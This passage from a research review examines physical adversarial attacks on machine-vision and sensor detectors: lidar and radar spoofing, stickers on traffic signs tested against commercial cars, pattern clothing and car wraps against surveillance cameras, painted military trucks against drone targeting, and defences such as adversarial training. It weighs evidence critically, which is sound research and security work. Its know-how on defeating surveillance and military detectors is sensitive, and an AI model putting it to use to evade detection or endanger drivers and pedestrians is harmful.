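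A car can also miss an object in some frames without hitting it. With this sensor, removal still fooled a detector up to 32% of the time, but the simulated car avoided the obstacle in all ten drives. The researchers think the car's tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, compensated for the missed detections. With the other sensors they simulated, the car hit the obstacle every time if the attack began early enough.

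*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks remain effective against lidars that mark their pulses by timing alone.

### Accurate detectors that accept more false cars

The detectors in these studies were mostly early designs. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, some of them recent, on altered recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, without transmitting any signals. To simulate false vehicles, they copied the points of real vehicles in the recordings into other scenes. To simulate removal, they used rates that Sato's group had measured in a 2025 follow-up with moving vehicles, where 90% to 100% of the points in the targeted part of the view vanished.

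The table gives results for six of the detectors. The false vehicles had 500 to 1,000 points and stood still on the road. The removal attack covered the widest part of the view.

| Detector | Frames used at once | Accuracy without attack (mean average precision) | False vehicle reported | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7% | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7% | 33% | 74% |
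| DSVT | 1 | 74.0% | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1% | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9% | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors resist removal better but accept more false vehicles. In their results, however, the number of frames a detector uses seems to affect how often it accepts false vehicles more than its accuracy does. DSVT, which uses one frame, is almost as accurate as PTT but accepted far fewer false vehicles. When CenterPoint used four frames instead of one, its accuracy rose only slightly, but the rate at which it accepted false vehicles rose from 32% to 45%. Combining several frames may give the detector more false points.

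The success rate for removal also included vehicles that the detector would have missed without an attack. A vehicle counted as missed unless a reported box overlapped its true position by at least 70%.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the attack works because of how lidar detectors are trained. Builders of these detectors often cut vehicles out of some recordings and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. The pasted vehicles can break physical rules, for instance by appearing in front of a wall without blocking the laser light that reaches it. An attacker's false vehicle can break the same rules, so a detector trained this way may have learned to accept it. If so, the attack works because the false vehicle lies within the training distribution.

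The evidence that pasting vehicles into training scenes makes a detector easier to fool with false vehicles is indirect. Zhang and colleagues gave PHiM a memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied. With the memory, removal attacks succeeded slightly less often, but false-vehicle attacks succeeded more often in five of six settings, by at most 6 percentage points. They argue that accumulated errors in memory are unlikely to explain the increase, which leaves the pasted examples as the remaining explanation. Training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles would test this more directly.

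The false vehicles came from the same collection that trained the detectors, so the simulated attacker also had very good data. Such a match made little difference in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the test with vehicles from another city and another lidar would show whether it mattered here.

### Radar echoes and radar pictures

A vehicle radar measures distance from an echo's delay and speed from the shift in its frequency. A transmitter that returns a delayed copy of the radar's signal can therefore add an object that isn't there. Strong noise can also hide a weak real echo. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues list earlier attacks that spoofed or jammed vehicle radars and ultrasonic parking sensors.

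Using a learned detector makes more difference when the false echo is incomplete. A real car returns echoes from many parts, and its turning wheels produce a spread of speeds, but a single copied echo has neither feature. A detector trained on complete cars might reject the copy, while a program that reports every strong echo would report it.

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud. In a SAR image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots whose arrangement changes with the viewing angle, and classifiers learn to recognise vehicles from these arrangements.

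*SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack in which reflectors near a vehicle add bright spots to a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image. A program chooses the arrangement that most misleads the classifier over a continuous range of viewing angles, much as expectation over transformation does for painted cars. With four reflectors and full access to AConvNet, a SAR image classifier, the attack had a fooling rate of 69.1% in simulation, but it was not tested with real reflectors or radar flights.

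A reflector is a real object that the radar records correctly, whereas a false lidar pulse makes the sensor record something that isn't there. With a reflector, the error arises in the classifier, so the attack should depend on what the classifier learned. *SAIPAS* reports the 69.1% for an attacker who has the classifier itself, so the figure is a poor guide to what someone with only similar training images could achieve.

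That second attacker is hard to study because public SAR images of vehicles are scarce. Many researchers use the same US Air Force collection, MSTAR, so the surrogate and target models tend to be trained on the same images. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) addresses a more realistic case, in which the attacker computes the attack on synthetic radar images and the target model classifies measured ones. An attacker can generate synthetic images from a 3D model of a vehicle without obtaining the target model's data.

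### Learning to imitate a radio transmitter

Some receivers use a learned classifier to check whether a signal comes from the expected transmitter. The waveform's signature combines the type of signal, small imperfections in the radio's hardware, and the changes the signal undergoes in transit, known as the channel. An attacker's replayed recording doesn't match this signature exactly because it has also passed through the attacker's equipment and a second channel.

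Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, had a neural network learn the signature instead. A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into false signals. The discriminator D receives real signals x and false ones, and gives each a probability of being real. In the standard form, the two networks compete over the value

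E[ ln D(x) ] + E[ ln(1 − D(G(z))) ]

where E stands for an average. The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If D gives real signals 0.9 and false ones 0.1, the value is −0.21. If it can no longer tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the value is −1.39, which is the best the generator can do against a well-trained discriminator.

In Shi and colleagues' version, the attacker runs the generator at a transmitter and the discriminator at a separate receiver. False signals therefore pass through the channel between them before reaching the discriminator, and the generator learns to account for the channel's effects. The defender accepted these signals as genuine much more often than random or replayed ones, even when using a deep network.

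Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, found the same advantage with different positions and movements of the radios. These comparisons appear to be simulations, although the researchers also ran the networks on small embedded computers to measure how quickly the networks could generate and classify signals.

This attacker doesn't need the defender's training set, because he can record examples whenever the transmitter he wants to imitate sends a signal. He uses the discriminator as a surrogate for the defender's classifier. He should know the training distribution well if his receiver picks up signals much as the defender's does, and less well if hills or buildings change the signals on the way to only one of the receivers.

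#### What the channel does to a computed signal

An attacker may instead add a small computed signal to someone else's transmission, to make a classifier mislabel it. We can think of each moment of a radio signal as an arrow with a length and a direction. On the way to the receiver, the channel shortens the arrow and turns it. Suppose the added signal would lower the correct label's score by G if it arrived unchanged. If the channel multiplies its length by a and turns it by an angle θ, the score falls by about

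a × G × cos θ

for a small signal. With no loss of strength, a turn of 60 degrees halves the effect and a turn of 90 degrees removes it. A turn of more than 90 degrees makes the correct label more likely. If the attacker knows nothing about the angle, the effect averages out to zero, and only a third of all possible angles preserve at least half of it.

In 2020, Brian Kim and colleagues simulated attacks on classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. Attacks designed without considering the channel, which alters a signal between the attacker's antenna and the receiver, did poorly once the signals had to pass through it. Attacks that took the channel into account could still fool the classifier. So even an attacker with the exact model and training data can fail if he doesn't know how the channel will alter his signal.

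### Pictures and recordings from under water

Side-scan sonar sends sound sideways from a boat or underwater vehicle and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. Passive sonar listens for ships without sending any sound. If a ship's propeller has four blades and turns twice a second, the noise may pulse eight times a second, which helps to identify the ship. According to *DEMONet* (2024), most learned models for recognising ships by sound now work from spectrograms.

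*Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes several attacks on deep learning models for sonar. One attack, LASA, alters side-scan images using a model of how surfaces scatter sound. Another study computed disturbances that resemble the black lines that appear in an image when part of the signal is lost. Another tested how adversarial noise in spectrograms affects convolutional networks and transformers. These attacks alter digital images and spectrograms, so they show that the models can be fooled but not that an attacker could produce the same changes with sound in water.

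The sea would change such a sound much as a radio channel changes a waveform. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) lists distance, water depth and wind speed among the conditions that alter what a passive sonar records. Despite its title, the paper is about training a model to rely less on these conditions, not about attacks. It tests the method by sorting recordings from ShipsEar, a public collection of ship sounds, into 12 classes.

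An attacker could download ShipsEar and train a surrogate on it, but he might still not know how a ship would sound through a particular hydrophone in a different depth of water. To imitate the ship, he would have to match both its noise and the water's effect on that noise. A recording made close to the ship might not match how it sounds from several kilometres away, and one made in a calm harbour might not match how it sounds in the open sea.

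## Tests of commercial products and reports from the battlefield

Most of the experiments so far end with the detector's output. In a finished product, other software decides what to do with each detection, and the maker usually keeps the model and its training data secret. Few researchers have run controlled tests on such products, and most of those tests involved cars that read traffic signs. Reports from the battlefield contain photographs and expert opinions but hardly any measurements.

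### Altered signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Its altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving, but one success doesn't show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, therefore tested four recent car models from brands that sell well in the United States. Their results don't identify the cars.

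Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs by rebuilding three published attacks that had already transferred between research models. Two were sticker designs, RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues and SIB by Zhao and colleagues. The third was FTE, a 2022 method whose inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. Wang and colleagues computed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which served as surrogates for the cars' own models. The surrogates were trained on COCO for stop signs and on ARTS, a road-sign collection, for speed limit signs. The researchers didn't know what data the cars' models had been trained on.

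Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), so there were five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two surrogates made 30 tests. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the ordinary signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 tests, the altered sign had no effect. The other two tests involved the same car, which missed the stop sign in all three runs of each. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. FTE had the best published transfer rate of the three, at 89.8%, but it failed on every car.

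A single failed test of three runs is weak evidence, because an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But the 28 failed tests add up to 84 runs without a success, which makes it unlikely that these attacks usually work on such cars.

The two successes would also have been hard to predict, because RP2 fooled the vulnerable car only when Faster R-CNN was the surrogate, and SIB fooled it only when YOLOv5 was. The results of Katzir and Elovici's digital tests were just as hard to predict from a single surrogate.

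### A memory for signs

Wang and colleagues then looked for something in the cars that could explain the failures. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds.

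Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed every time the car has a chance to store it. A false sign has to succeed only once. If the car has m chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others, the chances of overall success are

hiding a sign: xᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. A memory of this kind could be one reason Nassi and colleagues' phantom signs worked on commercial cars after appearing for only a fraction of a second.

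The attacks' success rate changes with distance. The researchers printed the three attacks, filmed them outdoors and ran the footage through the detectors each attack was designed on. They then estimated how a car whose system stores earlier detections would respond at 25 to 35 mph. The rows for each distance give the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
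|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimated success against a car with a memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hides the sign well at close range and fairly well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector finds it in 97% of frames. A car that stores the detection at that distance will still have it in memory when the sticker hides the sign again at closer range.

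The three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39% of frames against six public detectors that the attacker had not used, and their estimated success rate was 13% when memory was taken into account. The same estimate was 64% for Zhao and colleagues' method for faking a sign, although that method had looked weaker than their hiding method when the researchers counted single frames.

These estimates treat each chance as independent. The same sticker in the same light will probably succeed or fail several times in a row, so the real figures are likely higher for hiding and lower for faking.

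Memory also can't fully explain the 28 failures. Every attack failed on the one car of the four that had no lasting memory for signs, and the car that missed the stop signs did have such a memory. The low speed may have helped the cars. If a car can read a sign from 30 metres away and needs half a second to store it, it gets four or five chances at 30 mph and about 27 at 5 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would then hide the sign 62% of the time at 30 mph and 6% of the time at 5 mph.

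The carmakers may also have used training data quite unlike COCO and ARTS, or different kinds of model. Nobody outside the companies can tell these explanations apart, so although the attacks mostly failed, the test doesn't show how much better they would have done with the right training data.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

A car can recognise a stop sign and still run it if the recognition comes too late. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined how driving is affected when a detector misses a sign in some frames. The researchers filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often each detector found them at each distance. They then used these detection rates to simulate a car with its own tracking, planning and braking software.

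The tracker starts following an object after a set number of detections in a row and drops it after a set number of misses in a row. In the settings taken from Baidu's Apollo, these numbers are 4 and 6. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames, independently in each frame, the chance that six given frames in a row are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so the tracker will usually keep following a sign it has already found. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance rises to 53%. Requiring 40 misses in a row instead of six would lower it to 1.5%.

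The researchers tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each. Whenever the simulated car obeyed an ordinary stop sign, it also obeyed the altered one, although the best attack had an average success rate of 71% in single frames.

The stickers account for only about 5 points of that 71%, which is an average over nine distance ranges for RP2 on YOLOv2. This detector couldn't find even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and its average miss rate for the ordinary sign over the same ranges was 66%.

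#### Braking distance

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), it stops in 20 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s² and in 36 metres at 3.4 m/s².

In the films of the sign altered with FTE, YOLOv5 detected the sign in 88% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 4% at 30 to 35 metres. A car that brakes hard can stop from the shorter distance, and in the simulation it never ran the sign. With the same detector and stickers but gentle braking, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with another tracker's.

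Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car could still stop. With the redesigned attacks, the car ran the sign in 10% to 100% of trials, up from zero, depending on the attack, detector and speed. The attacker had the detector in both versions, so the improvement came from knowing how the car drives rather than more about its training data.

The car did less well with pedestrians. The researchers also tested shirts made with Xu and colleagues' 2019 method, before any redesign. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the wearer.

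| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Their finding that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system therefore applies to the stop signs they tested, not to hidden objects in general. However, the comparison did not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the collisions might have happened anyway, especially because YOLOv2 detects distant objects poorly. The simulation also covers only camera detection, and a car with radar or lidar might still have detected the pedestrian.

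### Patterns against surveillance cameras

The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after the Berlin police installed cameras with object recognition outside a busy subway station. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera that drew a box labelled "person" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away.

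The camera belonged to Weckert and ran YOLO, which he had also used to design the pattern, so the demonstration shows that the shirt works against a model the attacker owns. The police haven't disclosed what software their cameras run, and Weckert says he can't promise that the shirt works on them. Koebler reports no test on a police camera and gives no success rate. He also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, which avoids most of the wrinkles that made Xu and colleagues' T-shirts hard to design.

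Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, has made larger claims for his project noRecognition. TechSpot reports that he ran about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock licence plate readers and Axon body cameras. Each algorithm may need its own pattern, though. He told Fast Company Middle East that he was still looking for a single pattern that works across many models (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026).

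The millions of tests were digital. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project simulates printing and photography and has full access to the models' weights. Its best result against a detector extracted from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 62%. This figure is useful because the detector came from a product, but it applies to an attacker who already has the model.

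#### The wrapped Yaris

Swearingen also arranged a physical test with Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, he said they had proved the pattern effective, and several outlets reported that the camera had raised no alert. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* pointed out that this was one test on one camera, with no independent audit or raw log.

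Donut Media's video followed about three weeks later and showed a much more limited result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to react only after the team had also covered the windows. If the video shows the test that Swearingen announced in August, which seems likely, his success required covering the windows, which made the car unsafe to drive.

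According to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save a picture when its confidence is below 75%. His digital tests used a threshold of 25%, which is much harder for an attacker to get under. The bodywork pattern on the Yaris failed even at the easier 75% threshold, where the wrapped Peugeot in Di and colleagues' photograph, at 74%, would have counted as hidden.

The team apparently didn't test plain film over the bodywork and windows. Plain film might have had much the same effect as the computed pattern, because covering the windows hides one of the most recognisable parts of a car. Carscoops also reports that the camera uses details such as wheels and heat. Unlike most projects of this kind, the test used a real Flock camera, but the reports omit how many passes the car made and whether the camera was in ordinary service.

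### Striped trucks in Ukraine

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate online. *Нови бизарни руски тактики се шират низ бојното поле* (2026), from the North Macedonian outlet Независен Весник, reproduces posts dated 30 May and 1 June. The trucks were Ural and KAMAZ models, according to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*. Some had sharp zebra-like bands and others had rounded blotches, and the paint extended over the wheels and tyres. The broadcaster RFE/RL later described a truck with a swirling pattern.

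Ukraine was then using drones to attack supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front. Some of these drones, including the American-made Hornet, reportedly use image recognition to pick out possible targets. Observers concluded that the paint was meant to confuse that software. None of the reports quotes a Russian source confirming this.

Two experts explained to RFE/RL why striped paint might work. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that a detector trained on pictures of Russian vehicles would probably learn to use green paint and the "Z" that many of them carry. If the training pictures contain no stripes, he expects stripes to affect the detector's performance. He added that the builders of a military detector don't want it to generalise too freely, because one trained to recognise military buses should not also report school buses. Todd Humphreys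 of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint puts the trucks out of distribution.

The Russian army needs to know very little for this argument to hold. It knows what its own trucks look like, and the Ukrainian training data must consist largely of pictures of those trucks. The army doesn't know whether the builders also added altered or synthetic pictures.

Even if the training data contain no stripes, the painted stripes may have little or no effect, or they may hide a useful share of the trucks from some detectors. In earlier tests of unoptimised patterns, neither random pixels on trucks nor ordinary camouflage clothing did much, but random patterns on thermal clothing hid the wearer more often than ordinary clothes did.

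#### The Ukrainian reply and the costs of the paint

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting to it, but declined to give specifics. Humphreys also expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the detector's builders can retrain it on pictures of that scheme.

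The spokesman said that a human authorises every strike. In the Hornet attack sequence RFE/RL describes, the operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone flies to it. If the software misses a striped truck, the operator gets no flag but still has the video. An operator watching one drone may hardly notice, but someone supervising several depends more on the flags, so the paint could matter more as the software takes over more of the work.

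For now, the paint probably helps human drone operators spot the trucks. Fast Company (2026) notes that a black-and-white truck is much easier to see against a landscape than a green one under branches, and that developers could train a detector to treat the stripes as a sign of a Russian vehicle. According to an Economist article translated by Infobae, people still pilot most combat drones remotely and are unlikely to be fooled by the markings.

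Paint is also a poor defence against thermal cameras because it doesn't hide the engine's heat, which gives a drone another way to find a striped truck. Black stripes do get warmer in the sun than white ones, so Fast Company slightly overstates the case when it calls a striped truck thermally identical to any other.

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a miss rate for the striped trucks. The reports contain photographs, expert reasoning and statements from one side in the war, but no test on a Ukrainian detector. Ukrainian developers have good reason not to publish the results of such a test, but they could run one fairly easily by counting how many striped and how many green trucks an older version of their detector finds in drone footage taken at similar distances.

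### What ship losses showed about dazzle paint

Counting destroyed trucks wouldn't settle the matter either, as the similar paint on ships in the First World War shows. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised this "dazzle" camouflage in 1917 to make submarine commanders misjudge a ship's course and speed. Thousands of voyages and many sinkings later, analysts still couldn't agree on whether it worked. Fast Company gives these figures from a British Admiralty analysis of 1918:

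| | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which the ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships struck amidships | 41% | 52% |

The painted ships were attacked more often, but they were less likely to sink when a torpedo hit them. If the same share of attacks led to a hit in both groups, the two differences nearly cancel. Multiplying the attack rate by the share of hit ships that sank gives 0.63 for painted ships and 0.60 for unpainted ones.

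Even that comparison assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. The navy may have painted larger ships first, or ships on more dangerous routes, and larger ships might attract more attacks and survive more hits. The paint could then have had no effect, or a benefit that the greater danger concealed.

An American analysis looks more favourable, but its totals mean little without the number of voyages made by painted and unpainted ships. Between March and November 1918, submarines sank 78 unpainted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons and only 18 painted ones. Unpainted ships therefore made up 81% of the losses, and if they also made up about 81% of the voyages, the paint made no difference.

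Figures on truck losses would have the same gaps. The Russian army may paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, and nobody outside the army knows how many striped trucks drive past drones unharmed. The wreck of a truck also doesn't show whether software or a person found it. No one has claimed that the paint always works, and photographs of burnt-out striped trucks would show only that it sometimes fails.

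### Tyres on aircraft and Marines under a box

In 2023, observers noticed that Russia had laid car tyres across the wings of valuable parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres in a 2024 discussion of AI and targeting. RFE/RL quotes her as saying that when someone puts tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

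Moore would have been in a position to know of such tests, so her remark is better evidence than most comments on the trucks. But she gave no figures and named no models, and she called it a "classic unclassified example", so she may have been illustrating a general weakness rather than reporting a particular result. The tyres may also have had another purpose, such as protecting the wings from small drones. If they do confuse detectors, it is probably because nearly all overhead pictures of parked aircraft show wings with clean outlines.

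Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) contains the best-known story of people who beat a detector because they knew its training data. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to approach the system undetected.

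All eight succeeded. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked covered in branches from a fir tree. The Marines had no access to the model and did no computation. They had been the people in its training pictures, so they knew that the pictures only showed people walking, and they moved in ways that the pictures didn't contain.

This is the clearest example in the field of an attacker choosing an appearance absent from the training data, but it is a second-hand anecdote, and no record of the trial has been published. The detector was a prototype trained on a few days of footage of one small group, so it was probably much easier to fool than one trained on a large, varied dataset. A cardboard box also hides nearly everything that makes a person recognisable, so many detectors might have missed the Marines inside it regardless of training data.

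Stripes, tyres and boxes are all cheap and need no surrogate model. This fits the findings of *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by the American research institute RAND. RAND judged that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge about the target system and the attacker often has no practical way to make the necessary changes. It also found that ordinary methods of hiding things are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

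How much an attacker can learn about a detector depends on the target. Swearingen's project had a detector taken from a real camera, and anyone can download YOLO, so getting this knowledge is less of an obstacle for commercial products than RAND's conclusion about military systems would suggest. An army can rarely download its enemy's detector, but it knows what its own vehicles look like in the enemy's photographs, and that is all it needs to know to repaint them.

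## Tests of defences, including retraining and keeping the data secret

A builder can train a detector on adversarial patterns, blur suspicious parts of a picture before detection, or compare reports over time and across sensors. How well these defences work depends heavily on what the attacker knows about them. Zhang and colleagues also filmed their printed shirts and trousers in front of a hardened version of Faster R-CNN. Clothes designed against the ordinary version hid the wearer in 5% of frames, while clothes designed against the hardened version did so in 77%. Researchers call the second kind of test an adaptive attack, in which an informed attacker designs the pattern on the detector with its defence switched on.

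### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on a set of photographs. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each photograph:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with δ no larger than ε

θ stands for the detector's weights, x for a photograph, y its labels, δ the attacker's change to the photograph, and ε the limit on that change. In each training round, the program takes a few gradient steps to find a change that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph.

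The truck detector that relied on oblongness and a faint texture misses about 1% of trucks in ordinary use. If an attacker can change its measurements by a total length of 0.5, it misses practically all of them. The detector that does best under such changes gives the texture almost no weight. It misses only about 30% of the attacked trucks, but it also misses 15% of ordinary ones because the texture helps to detect them.

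A printed pattern changes a few pixels a lot rather than every pixel a little, so *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the perturbation δ by a mask that is 1 inside a patch and 0 elsewhere. It places a square patch at a random position on each object with 50% probability. It then divides the square into 64 parts, keeps the half with the steepest gradients, and changes those pixels by up to 64 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. It also changes every pixel in the picture by up to 4 steps.

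Computing a complete new patch in every round would take too long, because a photograph can contain many objects and each patch could go in many places. *IPG* (2025) describes the same problem. PBCAT reuses gradients that training computes anyway, so it needs close to the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested how well it found people. An informed attacker designed each pattern against the defended detector. The table gives AP50.

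| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Square patch | Ordinary rendered people | Patterned clothes | Camouflage-coloured clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi, which removes suspected patches | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training with faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

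PBCAT reduced detection performance on ordinary photographs of people by less than one point, but the informed attacker's clothes still lowered AP50 by more than 30 points. The results also varied between detectors. AP50 for the patterned clothes was only 17% with DN-DETR, a transformer.

Training on square patches alone left AP50 about the same as with no defence, at 35% for patches and below 2% for both kinds of clothes. Adding the faint changes raised the figure for patterned clothes to 25%, and choosing the patch's pixels by gradient raised it to 60% or 63% (the paper gives both). A builder who trains only on the kind of pattern he has already seen may therefore gain very little.

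Li and colleagues' evidence for real clothes is four videos in which the hardened detector found the wearer in most frames. They argue that tests in simulation are enough because printing usually weakens patterns. Printing does weaken them on average, but that average is a poor guide to how a particular defence will perform. Jedi had the highest AP50 of nine defences in simulation against one set of Zhang and colleagues' clothes, yet the real clothes hid the wearer from it in 88% of frames.

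### Adversarial training and unfamiliar pictures

A detector may also encounter attacks in pictures unlike those it trained on. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested this for the defence and technology company Thales in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They used classifiers that separate real faces from deepfakes (faces altered or generated by AI) and sorted their tests by the DUMB scheme, without its class balance criterion.

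The researchers trained five deepfake detectors (Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM) on FaceForensics++, which contains real videos and fakes made by four methods. They then attacked pictures from FaceForensics++ and from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made by a different face-swapping method. Each of the three attacks could change a colour value by at most 9 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that raises the detector's loss, while PGD takes several smaller steps. FPBA also works on the picture's frequencies, meaning its mix of fine and coarse detail.

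The researchers compared ordinary training with eleven kinds of adversarial training. Seven used one, two or all three attacks, generated on a model of the same design as the one being trained. The other four used attacks generated on several designs, either one attack at a time or all three together. Each adversarial training set was 80% unaltered pictures and 20% attacked ones. The twelve kinds of training, five models and 32 test sets gave 1,920 evaluations.

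The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks for the main strategies. "Same model" means the attacker's surrogate had the same design as the target.

| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same model | FaceForensics++, other model | Celeb-DF-V2, same model | Celeb-DF-V2, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
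| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, made on several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training protected the models mainly against the attacks used in training. On FaceForensics++, training on PGD cut the average success rate of the three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2% in the same-model case. PGD's success rate fell from 99.6% to about 0.1%, while FGSM and FPBA still succeeded about 30% of the time. When the researchers trained on two attacks and tested on the third, the third succeeded 30% to 36% of the time.

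Adversarial training did little harm to ordinary performance, measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random fake a higher score than a random real picture. On FaceForensics++, AUC was 95.4% with ordinary training and at least 94.3% with the reported adversarial strategies. On Celeb-DF-V2, it rose slightly, from 79.8% to about 82%.

None of these attackers was informed, because the researchers made every attack once, on the undefended models, and did not redesign it for the retrained ones. The 1.1% could rise a great deal if they redesigned the attacks, as the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' clothes did.

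On Celeb-DF-V2, training on PGD did not help, and the attack success rate in the same-model case rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Training on FGSM was worse still, and even the best strategies helped only slightly. These success rates count every attacked picture that the model got wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. Since the models were already much less accurate on Celeb-DF-V2, the attacks caused only part of the 53%.

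The paper's measure of improvement is also hard to reconcile with its success rates. It lists a 10% reduction for PGD training in the case where the average success rate rose by 5 points. Averaging the relative changes of individual models could explain the mismatch, but the success rates are safer to rely on.

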